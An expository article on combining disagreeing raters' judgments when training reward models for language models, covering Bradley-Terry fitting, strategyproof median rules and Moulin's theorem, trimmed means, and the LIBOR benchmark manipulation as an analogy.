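# Trimming dissenting raters when raters may misreport: median rules, outliers and reward models

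## How raters' judgments become a reward model, and why a rater might misreport

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it reproduces whatever its training text contains, including harmful and biased passages. In RLHF, which comes next, paid raters (also called annotators or labelers) judge samples of the model's output, and further training makes the outputs they favour more likely. Raters often disagree, and developers commonly respond by discarding the judgments furthest from the rest. This may protect the result from carelessness and sabotage, but it may also remove people who simply think differently, and it may give raters a reason to misreport their views. Economists have worked for more than 45 years on a simpler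 version of the problem, in which a group chooses a single point on a line, and have found exact answers for it.

### From comparisons to a policy

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the process into four steps. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then trains a reward model, a network that gives any output a numerical score, on the combined rankings. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. The trained model's way of choosing outputs is its policy, which is what users interact with. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they still have to combine the judgments of raters who disagree.

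Most raters compare two responses instead of grading one. As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out, a person cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can reliably tell which of two paragraphs is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the probability of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

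$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being chosen. To fit the model, the developer starts with the raters' choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most probable.

In the last step, training adjusts the policy to score well without moving too far from the model it started with, because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar text. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised solution in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. When $\beta$ is large, small differences in score lead to large differences in what the model produces.

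Human raters no longer supply all of this feedback. Computers can often check answers in mathematics and programming, and language models now label some comparisons, sometimes by applying written principles. Anthropic still engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the usual reason for keeping human raters: nobody can verify by rule whether a story is engaging. The dataset drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions.

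### Pooling is already an aggregation rule

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each response one score, which all raters are assumed to share. When raters want different things, no shared score exists, and the fitted score is a compromise between them. The fitting method determines how that compromise balances their preferences, whether or not the developer thought about it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every training objective of this kind implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

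Halpern and colleagues state a theorem about Bradley-Terry models in the ideal case, where comparisons are unlimited and each response has its own freely adjustable score. In that case, the fitted scores rank responses exactly by their Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century voting method. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The theorem holds because, at the best fit, no change to a single score can improve the fit, which forces each response's average predicted win rate to equal its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

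For example, five raters compare responses A, B and C. Three of them rank A first, B second and C third; the other two rank B first, C second and A third. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons. B wins 70 percent, because all five raters put it above C. The fitted reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that B will beat A about 58 percent of the time, although three of the five raters preferred A to B.

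Suppose the developer had first taken a majority vote on each pair, as many prominent projects do. A beats both B and C by three to two, so the same reports produce a different winner, A. Halpern and colleagues note that the pooled fit favours responses that few people object to, while critics reply that it favours bland ones. Majority voting has a drawback too, because it discards the losing side's labels on every pair.

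Real reward models depart from the ideal case because one network scores all responses and cannot set each score freely. For reward models that are linear in fixed features, Halpern and colleagues report a proof that fitting can rank one response below another even when every rater preferred the first.

### What a rater can gain

The example of the five raters also shows why someone might lie. Suppose one of the three who favour A reports the order A, C, B, putting B last despite not believing that C is better than B. The table shows the consequences if all three responses start out equally likely and β is 5.

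| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won, all honest | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted score (A set to 0) | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |
| Share of the policy's answers | 18% | 82% | under 0.1% |
| Comparisons won, one misreport | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Fitted score (A set to 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Share of the policy's answers | just under 50% | just under 50% | 0.7% |

One false report nearly triples how often the policy produces the rater's favourite response. The downside for the rater is a chance below one percent that the policy produces the response they like least.

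The rater here cares about the final policy and treats the reward model as a means to it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption and proves that existing methods are open to manipulation by such raters. Its hypothetical example is a labeler who skews comparisons to reinforce narratives they favour. Such manipulation may be less common than the table suggests, because a successful lie requires some idea of what the other raters will report, and each rater has little overall weight in a dataset with thousands of them. But a rater can have considerable weight on a single item. Wang and colleagues, for example, collected only three to five judgments per comparison.

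### Four reasons for an outlying report

Suppose seven raters score how acceptable a response is on a scale from 0 to 10. Six give scores between 3 and 6, and the seventh gives a 10. The seventh rater could have arrived at that score in at least four ways.

The rater may have been careless. Raters who earn by the task gain from hurrying, and some click without reading.

A dissenting rater may also be sincere, and sincere dissent is common in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with four judgments each. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, also acknowledges that raters can differ because of individual preference, without anyone having misunderstood the task.

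A third rater thinks the right score is 7 but reports 10 to pull the result upwards. This is strategic exaggeration. The report is false, but it reflects a real preference, and the rater might have reported 7 under a different aggregation rule.

The remaining possibility is malicious corruption, where someone who wants to damage the model, or who has taken over a rater's account, submits a number that reflects no view of the response. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish this from the case they study. Researchers who work on corruption assume that an adversary controls some fraction of the data and study how much harm that fraction can do. Better incentives do little to stop someone whose aim is harm, so the defence has to limit how far any one report can move the outcome.

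All four raters wrote down the same number, so they are the same distance from the group, and a formula that uses only that distance must treat them alike. Such a formula can also miss bad reports, because they need not be far from the group. A rater who gives the most common answer to every question without reading will agree with the group much of the time. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found in real data that most spammers' answers looked like those of genuine raters, and that the spammers who stood out tended to repeat a fixed answer. A strategic rater who knows about the filter can also report numbers just close enough to the group to pass it.

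Telling the four apart takes other information, such as response times, attention checks, repeated questions, or knowledge of which group a rater belongs to. Using group information also requires enough data. *NUTMEG* (2025) tests a method for recovering a minority's true opinions from labels that include spam, using simulated data with a 10 percent spam rate. The smaller the minority, the more judgments per item the method needed.

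Coyne argues that whether dissent is a fault depends on what the raters are for. If they stand in for the designers and apply the designers' views to new cases, a rater who keeps diverging is doing the job badly. Coyne puts OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project in this category, since it used 75 percent agreement with the researchers as a soft threshold in choosing raters. If raters instead supply evidence about some fact, agreement is a reasonable sign of quality. But if that fact is what a population prefers, or if raters have authority because they represent that population, removing dissenters defeats the purpose. The theory of strategic reporting fits these last two cases best, because it assumes that the outcome should serve each person's preference.

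### Honest reports and good outcomes

That theory uses two standards, the first of which concerns incentives. A rule for combining raters' reports into one outcome is strategyproof if no rater can ever get an outcome they truly prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Averaging is not strategyproof. Suppose three raters have ideal points at 3, 4 and 8 on the ten-point scale. Honest reports average to 5, but if the rater at 8 reports 10, the average rises to about 5.7, which is closer to what that rater wants. The median, or middle report, is 4 in both cases. In 1980, Hervé Moulin published a theorem that identifies all the strategyproof rules on a line. A rule is approximately strategyproof if misreporting can gain a rater no more than a stated small amount. For reward models, Kleine Buening and colleagues define both versions in terms of expected results, because a rater's choices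 between responses are partly random.

The second standard is social cost, which measures how well the outcome serves the raters as a group. It is the sum of the distances between the outcome and each rater's ideal point. With ideal points at 3, 4 and 8, an outcome of 5 has a social cost of 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, and an outcome of 4 has a social cost of 5. Social cost is calculated from the raters' true ideal points, even though the rule chooses the outcome using only the reported ones.

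### Two things that "trimming" can mean

In everyday data work, trimming means removing reports before combining them. In a case Wang and colleagues describe, raters mark each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The developers keep the three marks that agree most with one another, average them and round to a whole number. If even those three lie more than two points apart, they drop the item. Suppose the marks are −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. All five average to zero, which favors neither response. The three closest average to 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the reward model learns that the second response is better. The HelpSteer2 project also removed judgments from raters who consistently agreed little with the others.

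The other meaning leaves the reports alone and changes the objective. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with a department choosing a venue for its annual party. One colleague lives three hours away, and last year everybody else had to travel at least an hour because of him. This year the organiser judges venues only by the others' travel time. In general, the designer picks a number z and computes the social cost without the z people furthest from the outcome. The rule can still use those people's reports, and the outcome still applies to them.

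If five raters truthfully report ideal points of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, removing the most distant report before averaging moves the outcome from 4.8 to 3.5. Under the second meaning with z = 1, the rule might still return the median, 4, and only the assessment of that outcome changes. Its total distance from the raters' ideal points falls from 10 to 4, because the sum no longer includes the distance of 6 between 4 and 10.

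The two kinds of trimming affect incentives differently because incentives depend on the rule. Removing reports changes the rule. The rater at 10 can now gain by reporting 5.5, because the filter then drops the 2 as the report furthest from the median, and the average of the rest is about 4.4 instead of 3.5. If the designer instead leaves people out of the objective and keeps the same rule, nobody gains a new reason to lie, so a strategyproof rule stays strategyproof however many people are left out. Leaving them out can change how close the rule comes to the best achievable cost. But if the designer picks whichever point minimises the trimmed cost of the reports, trimming the objective also affects incentives, because a rater's report then determines whether that rater counts. Reporting 5.5 instead of 10 moves the chosen point from between 3 and 4 to between 4 and 5.

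## The median on a line: why it rewards honest reports

Whether a false report pays off depends on both the rule and what the rater wants. The classic results assume that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each rater has one favourite point on the scale, the peak, and on either side of it likes points less the further away they are. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, states the condition formally. A rater with peak p prefers p to every other point, and prefers x to y whenever y < x < p or p < x < y. The condition does not compare points on opposite sides of the peak. A rater whose peak is 6 must prefer 7 to 8 and 5 to 4, but may rank 9 above or below 5. In the special case where a rater's loss is the distance from the peak, the rater must also prefer 5 to 9, because 5 is closer to 6.

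Suppose five raters score a response from 0 to 10, and their ideal scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. Honest reports average 5.2. The rater at 6 wants a higher average and can get exactly 6 by reporting 10. The rater at 4 wants a lower one and can bring the honest average down to 4.4 by reporting 0. If both exaggerate, the average returns to 5.2, but if either one then went back to an honest report, the average would move further from that rater's ideal score. Once all five raters choose the reports that bring the average as close as possible to their own ideal scores, the reports are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, with an average of 5. The average has hardly changed, but four of the five reports are now false, and anyone who later used them as data would wrongly conclude that the panel was polarised.

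The median of the honest reports is 5. It stays at 5 when the rater at 6 reports 10, because that rater was already above the median.

### Why no single lie pays

The proof that the median is strategyproof has three steps. Consider one rater, hold the others' reports fixed, and let m be the median when that rater is honest.

1. If the rater's ideal point is m, the rater already has their favourite outcome.
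2. If the ideal point is above m, any other report at or above m leaves the median where it is. A report below m either leaves the median alone or lowers it, which takes it further from the rater's ideal point.
3. If the ideal point is below m, the same argument applies in mirror image.

For example, if the rater at 6 reports 3, the median falls from 5 to 4. The proof holds even if the rater knows every other report, and whether or not the other raters are honest. It also doesn't matter how the rater compares points on opposite sides of their peak, because a rater whose peak is above the median can only move it down, away from that peak, by misreporting.

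In *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, Border and Jordan (1981) call a rule uncompromising if a rater cannot change the outcome by reporting a more extreme position on the same side of it. The mean lacks this property because changing any report changes the mean. Reweighting or smoothing the mean does not help, because Border and Jordan's results imply that if a strategyproof rule varies smoothly with the reports and always returns the raters' ideal point when they all share one, it copies a single rater.

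The median also minimises social cost, which is the total distance between the outcome and the raters' positions. Moving the outcome from 5 to 5.2 takes it 0.2 further from the raters at 2, 4 and 5, and 0.2 closer to the raters at 6 and 9, so the total distance rises from 9 to 9.2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) give the general argument in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*. With 2k + 1 raters, any step away from the median increases the distance for at least k + 1 of them and reduces it for at most k. With an even number of raters, every point between the two middle reports minimises the total distance, and a fixed choice, such as always taking the lower one, keeps the rule strategyproof.

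Honest reporting can conflict with the designer's goal, for example when the goal is to minimise the worst-off rater's distance from the outcome. The best point is then halfway between the extremes, and raters can manipulate it. With ideal points at 0 and 1, the second rater can report 2 and move the outcome from 0.5 to 1. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that every strategyproof rule without randomness sometimes leaves the worst-off rater at least twice as far away as necessary. Suppose a rule always did better than that, and returned some point q of at least 0.5 for ideal points at 0 and 1. If the second rater's ideal point were q instead of 1, the rule would have to choose a point strictly between 0 and q. That rater could then report 1 and get q exactly, so the rule would not be strategyproof. If q is below 0.5, the mirror image of this argument applies.

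### Moulin's theorem and its phantom points

The median is one member of a larger family. Moulin's 1980 theorem covers rules that treat all raters alike and use only their reported peaks. Such a rule is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences exactly when it has the following form. The designer fixes n + 1 values in advance, called phantom points, adds them to the n reports, and takes the median of all 2n + 1 numbers:

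$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\text{median}(x_1,\dots,x_n,\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n+1})$$

Weymark's proof shows that the number n + 1 comes from the rule's behaviour at the extremes. Suppose a rule meets the theorem's conditions on a scale from 0 to 10. It has one outcome when everyone reports 10, another when one rater reports 0 and the rest report 10, and so on until everyone reports 0. These n + 1 outcomes, some of which may be equal, are the phantom points. They matter for less extreme reports too, because strategyproofness makes the rule uncompromising. If the outcome matches nobody's report, the reports below it can move to 0 and those above it to 10 without changing it, so it must be one of the phantom points.

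Some of these rules are not Pareto-efficient, meaning they sometimes return a point when another would suit everyone better. On a line, an efficient rule always returns a point between the lowest and highest ideal points, so it must return 0 if everyone wants 0 and 10 if everyone wants 10. This requires one of the n + 1 phantoms to be at each end of the scale. Those two cancel out, which leaves n − 1 for the designer to choose.

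The table applies five such rules to ideal scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9.

| Six phantom points | Outcome | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | Returns the ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6 | Returns the fourth-smallest report |
| 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 10 | 3 | Keeps a default of 3 unless every report lies on the same side of it |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5 | Gives the result that averaging reaches once everyone exaggerates as far as it pays |
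| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | Ignores the raters, and so is not Pareto-efficient |

The second row is an example of an order statistic, which is the k-th smallest report for a fixed k. Any order statistic can be produced by placing n + 1 − k phantoms at the bottom of the scale and k at the top, then taking the median of the phantoms and reports together. If a developer wants two worried raters out of five to be able to hold an acceptability score down, they can use the second-smallest report, which is 4 here. This rule increases a minority's influence without giving anyone a reason to lie.

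A group of raters cannot lie in a way that benefits every member either. To raise the median above 5, at least one rater whose ideal point is 5 or lower must report a number above 5, and that rater ends up worse off. Weymark notes that all of Moulin's characterisations still hold if the designer requires this property. Procaccia and Tennenholtz justify defining it this way by assuming that members cannot pay one another. With payments, the raters at 6 and 9 could bribe the rater at 5 to report 6. They would gain one point each, and the rater at 5 would lose only one.

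The theorem needs a qualification when raters care only about distance from their ideal point. This narrower range of preferences removes some reasons to lie, so more rules might be strategyproof. Border and Jordan showed that there are no additional strategyproof rules among unanimous ones, meaning rules that return the shared ideal point whenever all raters have the same one. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that there are additional rules without that condition. For example, a rule could return 10 if most reports are above 5, and 0 otherwise. A rater at 4 who cares only about distance prefers 0 to 10 and has no reason to lie. No set of phantom points produces this rule, because its outcome jumps from 0 to 10. If preferences only had to be single-peaked, the rater at 4 could prefer 10 to 0 and would then gain by reporting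 6.

Collapsing scores into "accept" or "reject" has this form, so the exception has some practical interest. It does not affect the efficient rules, which Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove are still exactly the medians with n − 1 phantoms. Deligkas and colleagues state the version with n + 1 phantoms for plain distance without the unanimity condition. Their results on outliers still hold, because when all raters agree, the lowest possible cost is zero, and any rule that keeps its cost within a fixed multiple of the lowest must then return the point they agree on.

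### Where the premises can fail

Single-peakedness is easy to violate. Suppose the scale runs from refusing a risky question (0) to answering it in full (10). The rater at 9 may think a half-answer is the worst of all, because it is both unhelpful and unsafe, and so prefer 4 to 5. This rater gains by reporting 0, which moves the median from 5 to 4. The lie is risky, though, because if the other four reports had been 2, 4, 8 and 9, it would have moved the median from 8 to 4. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies how much voters must know about one another to manipulate median rules safely when their preferences may take any form. If their preferences are single-peaked, they cannot gain by misreporting, however much they know.

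A rater may also accept a range of scores, such as anything from 4 to 6. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) examines rules that combine people's reported intervals into one, using only each person's favourite interval. With an odd number of people, the median rule is the only one that is efficient, strategyproof and treats everyone equally. But no such rule also prevents groups from gaining by misreporting together, as the median does when people report single points. Border and Jordan show that when judgments have several separate dimensions, taking the median on each dimension separately keeps raters honest only under strong conditions on their preferences.

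Anonymity, the requirement to treat all raters alike, matters less for honesty. Without it, Weymark's version of the theorem has up to 2ⁿ parameters, one for each subset of raters, and the additional rules this allows are also strategyproof. Border and Jordan give a real example from the consortium of oil companies that set Iran's output from 1954. Each company's vote had a fixed weight, and the consortium chose the highest output level that had support from companies with at least 70 percent of the weight, counting a vote for a higher level as support. A developer could likewise give more weight to raters who did well on earlier test questions. But if the weights depend on how closely a rater's current report matches the others', the rater can change the weight by changing the report.

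The theorem also assumes that each rater has one ideal point and submits one report. Procaccia and Tennenholtz show that minimising total distance is not strategyproof when one person controls several points. Suppose a developer sets one strictness level by taking the median of raters' marks on several sample responses. One rater's honest marks are 0, 5 and 5, and a second rater's are 0 and 0, so the median is 0. If the first rater reports 5 three times, the median becomes 5, and the total distance from their honest marks falls from 10 to 5.

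The assumption that raters care only about the outcome is perhaps the least realistic one for paid raters. A rater who expects a bonus for agreeing with colleagues, or who fears removal for disagreeing, has a reason to report whatever the colleagues will probably say. The median does nothing to prevent this. Strategyproofness also gives raters only a weak incentive to be honest and no motive for effort, because an honest report is never worse than a lie but is often no better. The rater at 9 gets an outcome of 5 from any report between 5 and 10, so they lose nothing by choosing a number in that range without reading the response.

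### Resistance to outliers is a different property

Statisticians also value the median because extreme values barely affect it, an advantage separate from its effect on incentives. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, recall Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest at an English fair, where around 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. If a few people had guessed zero or a million pounds, the median would not have changed, but the average could have become useless. Dietrich and List also point out that the median requires only an ordering of the possible answers. An average requires meaningful distances between them, which labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" may not have.

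The median is both robust and strategyproof because it depends on which side of it each report lies, not on how far away the report is. Neither a careless rater nor a strategic one therefore gains influence by giving an extreme report. Robustness concerns how far bad reports can move the outcome, whatever the motive behind them, while strategyproofness concerns whether a rater can move it in a direction they like by misreporting, even slightly.

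A rule can be strategyproof without resisting outliers, or the reverse. Returning the highest report is strategyproof, since it is an order statistic, but a single careless 10 sets the result. A trimmed mean, which averages the reports left after removing the extremes, limits the damage from a few wild values but can still reward deliberate misreporting. The median resists outliers only up to a point. If saboteurs take over the accounts of the raters at 2 and 4 and report 10, the median jumps from 5 to 9. That is still within the range of the three honest reports, but a third saboteur could push it to 10.

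Zampetakis and Zhang (2023), in *Bayesian Strategy-Proof Facility Location via Robust Estimation*, prove that robustness implies a weaker form of strategyproofness. If the raters' ideal points are independent draws from one distribution, and a few corrupted reports can move a rule's outcome only slightly, then a few liars can gain only slightly on average over those draws. They also show that robustness does not guarantee exact strategyproofness in general, because one outlier-resistant version of the median for two dimensions lacks it.

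Even the mean becomes approximately strategyproof in a large group, because each rater has so little influence on it. On a scale from 0 to 10, one rater among a thousand can shift the mean by at most 0.01, which leaves little reason to lie. One rater among five can shift it by 2, and one among three by more than 3. When only a handful of raters judge each comparison, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, the choice between a mean and a median therefore substantially affects how far a dishonest rater can move the result.

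## Averaging after the extremes are removed: incentives in theory and on real panels

The mean gives every rater a reason to exaggerate, and the median ignores how far apart the reports are. A trimmed mean is a compromise between them. It sorts the reports, drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. The version that drops only the highest and lowest reports is often called the "Olympic mean", because some sports use it for judges' scores. Dropping nothing gives the ordinary mean, and dropping everything except the middle report gives the median. Dropping an exaggerated report does not cancel its effect, though many people expect trimming to defeat exaggeration because the most exaggerated report is dropped first.

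### How a dropped report still moves the result

Suppose again that five raters have ideal scores of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. If all are honest, the Olympic mean drops the 2 and the 9 and averages 4, 5 and 6, which gives 5. If the rater whose ideal is 6 reports 10 instead, the rule drops the 2 and the 10 and averages 4, 5 and 9, which gives 6, that rater's ideal score. The trimmed mean is therefore not strategyproof.

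This rater can only move the result between 11/3 (about 3.67) and 6. The other four reports are 2, 4, 5 and 9. If the rater reports a number x between 2 and 9, the rule keeps x and the result is (4 + 5 + x)/3. If x is below 2, the rule drops it and keeps the 2, so the result is 11/3. If x is above 9, the rule drops it and keeps the 9, so the result is 6. The same limits would hold on an unbounded scale, where a single rater could move the ordinary mean by any amount.

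Most rating scales do have ends, however, and on the scale from 0 to 10 the same rater can move the ordinary mean only between 4 and 6. That is a range of 2 points, compared with 2.33 for the Olympic mean, so here trimming has slightly increased the rater's influence. To see why, suppose there are n raters and the rule drops k reports from each end. Sort the other n − 1 reports from $y_1$ to $y_{n-1}$. The distance over which one rater can move the result is

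$$\frac{y_{n-k}-y_k}{n-2k}$$

where, for the untrimmed mean, $y_0$ and $y_n$ stand for the two ends of the scale. More trimming shrinks the top of the fraction, because the two reports in it lie closer to the middle. It also shrinks the bottom, because fewer reports share the average and each one weighs more. In the example, the fraction is 10/5 for the mean, 7/3 for the Olympic mean and 1/1 for the median.

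Trimming does better when the other raters nearly agree. If their reports were 4, 4, 5 and 5, one rater could still move the mean by 2 points but could move the Olympic mean by only a third of a point. The same rater could move the median by a full point, from 4 to 5, though only the median removes the reason to lie.

Trimming also changes who has a reason to exaggerate. With honest reports of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the raters at 2 and 9 cannot gain by reporting more extreme scores, because the rule already drops their reports. The moderate raters can gain. The rater at 6 can raise the result from 5 to 6 by reporting 10, and the rater at 4 can lower it from 5 to about 4.33 by reporting 0. But once the rater at 6 has reported 10, the rule keeps the 9, and the rater at 9 can then raise the result from 6 to about 6.33 by also reporting 10.

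None of this applies if the developer takes a median after trimming. The median of the five scores is still 5 after removing the 2 and the 9, and after removing the 4 and the 6 as well. Removing equal numbers from both ends never changes which report is in the middle, so the rule stays strategyproof. It also stays strategyproof if the developer always removes, for example, the two highest reports and none of the lowest, because the median of the rest is then an order statistic. In both cases the developer fixes in advance how many reports to remove from each end, whereas with a distance filter those numbers depend on the reports.

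### LIBOR

This weakness proved most expensive in banking. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it could borrow. A calculation agent dropped roughly the top and bottom quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest. Euribor, a similar benchmark for the euro, dropped about 15 percent from each end. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on these rates. In 2012, a US regulator fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting.

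Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, call it a common misconception that a single bank could not move a trimmed benchmark. In their example from June 29, 2012, seven banks submitted rates for the Australian dollar, and the rule dropped the highest and the lowest. If the lowest bank had instead matched the highest, a submission of 4.03 percent would have replaced one of 3.99 percent among the five that counted. The benchmark would have risen by 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that it stood to make or lose €68 million for each basis point.

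The study repeated this exercise on 1,895 days of submissions between 2005 and 2012, and found these average effects:

| Benchmark | Banks on the panel in June 2012 | One bank misreports | Three banks collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 1.13 basis points | 3.47 basis points |
| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

A larger panel greatly reduced the effect of a changed submission. The untrimmed mean was the easiest to move, and replacing the trimmed mean with the median cut the effect by about a third. *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (2017), the published version, likewise concludes that other ways of calculating the rates could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation. These figures measure the opportunity to manipulate, because the researchers took the actual submissions as given and calculated how changing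 one would have affected the rate. Banks might have submitted different numbers under a different rule.

Looking for extreme submissions would not have identified the banks that misreported. Most LIBOR banks had their submissions included in the average only about half the time, and they moved in and out regularly, so an extreme submission was not unusual. Eisl and colleagues cite earlier work by Snider and Youle, who found that submissions clustered near the trimming cut-offs. A bank that fears detection would stay near the cut-off, because going beyond it adds risk without moving the benchmark any further.

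LIBOR also differs from the problem that Moulin's theorem solves, in which people report the outcome they want and the median gives them no reason to misstate it. LIBOR asked each bank for a fact, its borrowing cost, but a bank with money at stake in the benchmark wanted the result to be as high or as low as possible. The median can limit how much a bank that wants a high rate achieves by overstating its costs, but it does not stop the bank from overstating them. The same holds for a rater who is asked whether an answer is accurate but cares more about which answers the model will give.

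### When every rater responds

The LIBOR calculations change up to three submissions and hold the others fixed. In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) work out where the reports end up if all raters respond to one another. The usual test of stability is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing their own report. That test is of little use here because the raters pass it whenever they all report the same number. If all five report 8, for example, the Olympic mean drops any single report that differs, so no rater can change the result alone. Louis and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, strong equilibrium, in which no group of raters can change their reports together in a way that benefits every member.

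Under this test, they prove that trimming does not reduce exaggeration until it reaches the median. With any less trimming, every rater who wants a result lower than the final one reports the bottom of the scale, and every rater who wants a higher one reports the top. Only a rater whose ideal point is exactly the final result may report something in between.

Trimming does change the result of this exaggeration. Suppose that j of five raters report 10 and the others report 0. The mean is then 2j. The Olympic mean drops one report from each end, and for j between 1 and 4 it equals 10(j − 1)/3, which gives 0, 3.33, 6.67 or 10. Louis and colleagues show that these values act as phantom points, meaning that the final result is the median of the four values and the five true ideal points. The table applies this to one of their examples, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, with ideal points at 0.5, 1.5,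 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5.

| Rule | Reports in equilibrium | Result | Total distance from ideal points | Distance for the worst-off rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 4 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Olympic mean | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 3.33 | 13.8 | 5.2 |
| Median | 0, 0, 2.5, 10, 10 | 2.5 | 13 | 6 |

Raters submit the same false reports under the mean and the Olympic mean. More trimming brings the result closer to the median rater's ideal point, which lowers social cost, but moves it away from the two raters in the minority. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), the published version by Louis and colleagues, states this as a general trade-off in which trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the smallest one. A developer who trims to get a moderate result may therefore get the opposite. If raters are honest, trimming can have either effect, depending on where their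 ideal points lie.

The prediction requires raters to know roughly what the others want and which side of the final result they will be on. People who label text alone at home usually don't know this, though colleagues arguing over an office thermostat might.

### One party with many accounts

A single party that controls many of the reports poses a different threat. A company could pay raters to favour its products, or one person could register under many names. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2026) studies this problem for financial benchmarks that combine many market prices. In one case, a trader spent $10 million distorting the price feed of the lending platform Mango Markets, then borrowed and withdrew more than $116 million against the inflated collateral.

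In the model, the manipulator wants to shift the result by a given amount, Δ, and can change any input. Each change has a fixed cost k and a variable cost c(q) that grows with the size q of the change. The best rule maximizes the minimum cost of a successful manipulation. The comparison covers every rule that returns the centre when the inputs are spread symmetrically around it, including the mean, the median and all trimmed means.

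Suppose that 100 accounts would all honestly report the same score and that the manipulator wants to raise the result by one point. Let the variable cost be the square of the change, so that moving one report by 2 points costs 4 units on top of the fixed cost. The model then gives approximately these minimum costs:

| Fixed cost per account | Mean | Trimmed mean, a quarter dropped from each end | Median |
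|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 2 | 283 | 225 | 150 |
| 12 | 693 | 800 | 650 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 4,340 | 5,050 |

With no fixed cost, the mean costs the most to manipulate. Large changes are disproportionately costly, so the manipulator does best to move all 100 reports by one point. Trimming lowers the cost. If the manipulator moves only 75 reports, the trimmed mean drops the 25 honest ones left at the bottom, so they don't need to be moved. The median requires moving only about 50. In the first two rows, the developer who trims discards the honest reports that would have made manipulation more costly.

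With a fixed cost of 100, changing many accounts is expensive, so the best attack on the mean moves just 10 of them by 10 points each. Trimming blocks this attack because it drops all 10. To move the median, the manipulator has to pay the fixed cost for about half the panel. The third row lies in between. The manipulator would move about 29 reports by 3.5 points under the mean, 50 by 2 points under the trimmed mean, and 50 by one point under the median, and the trimmed mean is the most expensive of the three to manipulate.

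Hernando-Veciana's proof relies on the fact that some manipulations leave the reports spread symmetrically around the new, false centre, which shifts the result of every rule in the comparison by the same amount. If the cheapest way to manipulate one rule is of this kind, the same manipulation works on every other rule at the same cost, so no other rule can cost more to manipulate. Moving all the reports equally is one such manipulation, and it is the cheapest one against the mean when there are no fixed costs and the variable cost rises ever more steeply. When there are only fixed costs, a manipulation of this kind is among the cheapest against the median.

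When both costs matter and the fixed cost is large enough, the best share to drop from each end is

$$\tau^*=\frac12\left(1-\frac{c'(2\Delta)}{\bar c(2\Delta)}\right),\qquad \bar c(q)=\frac{k+c(q)}{q}$$

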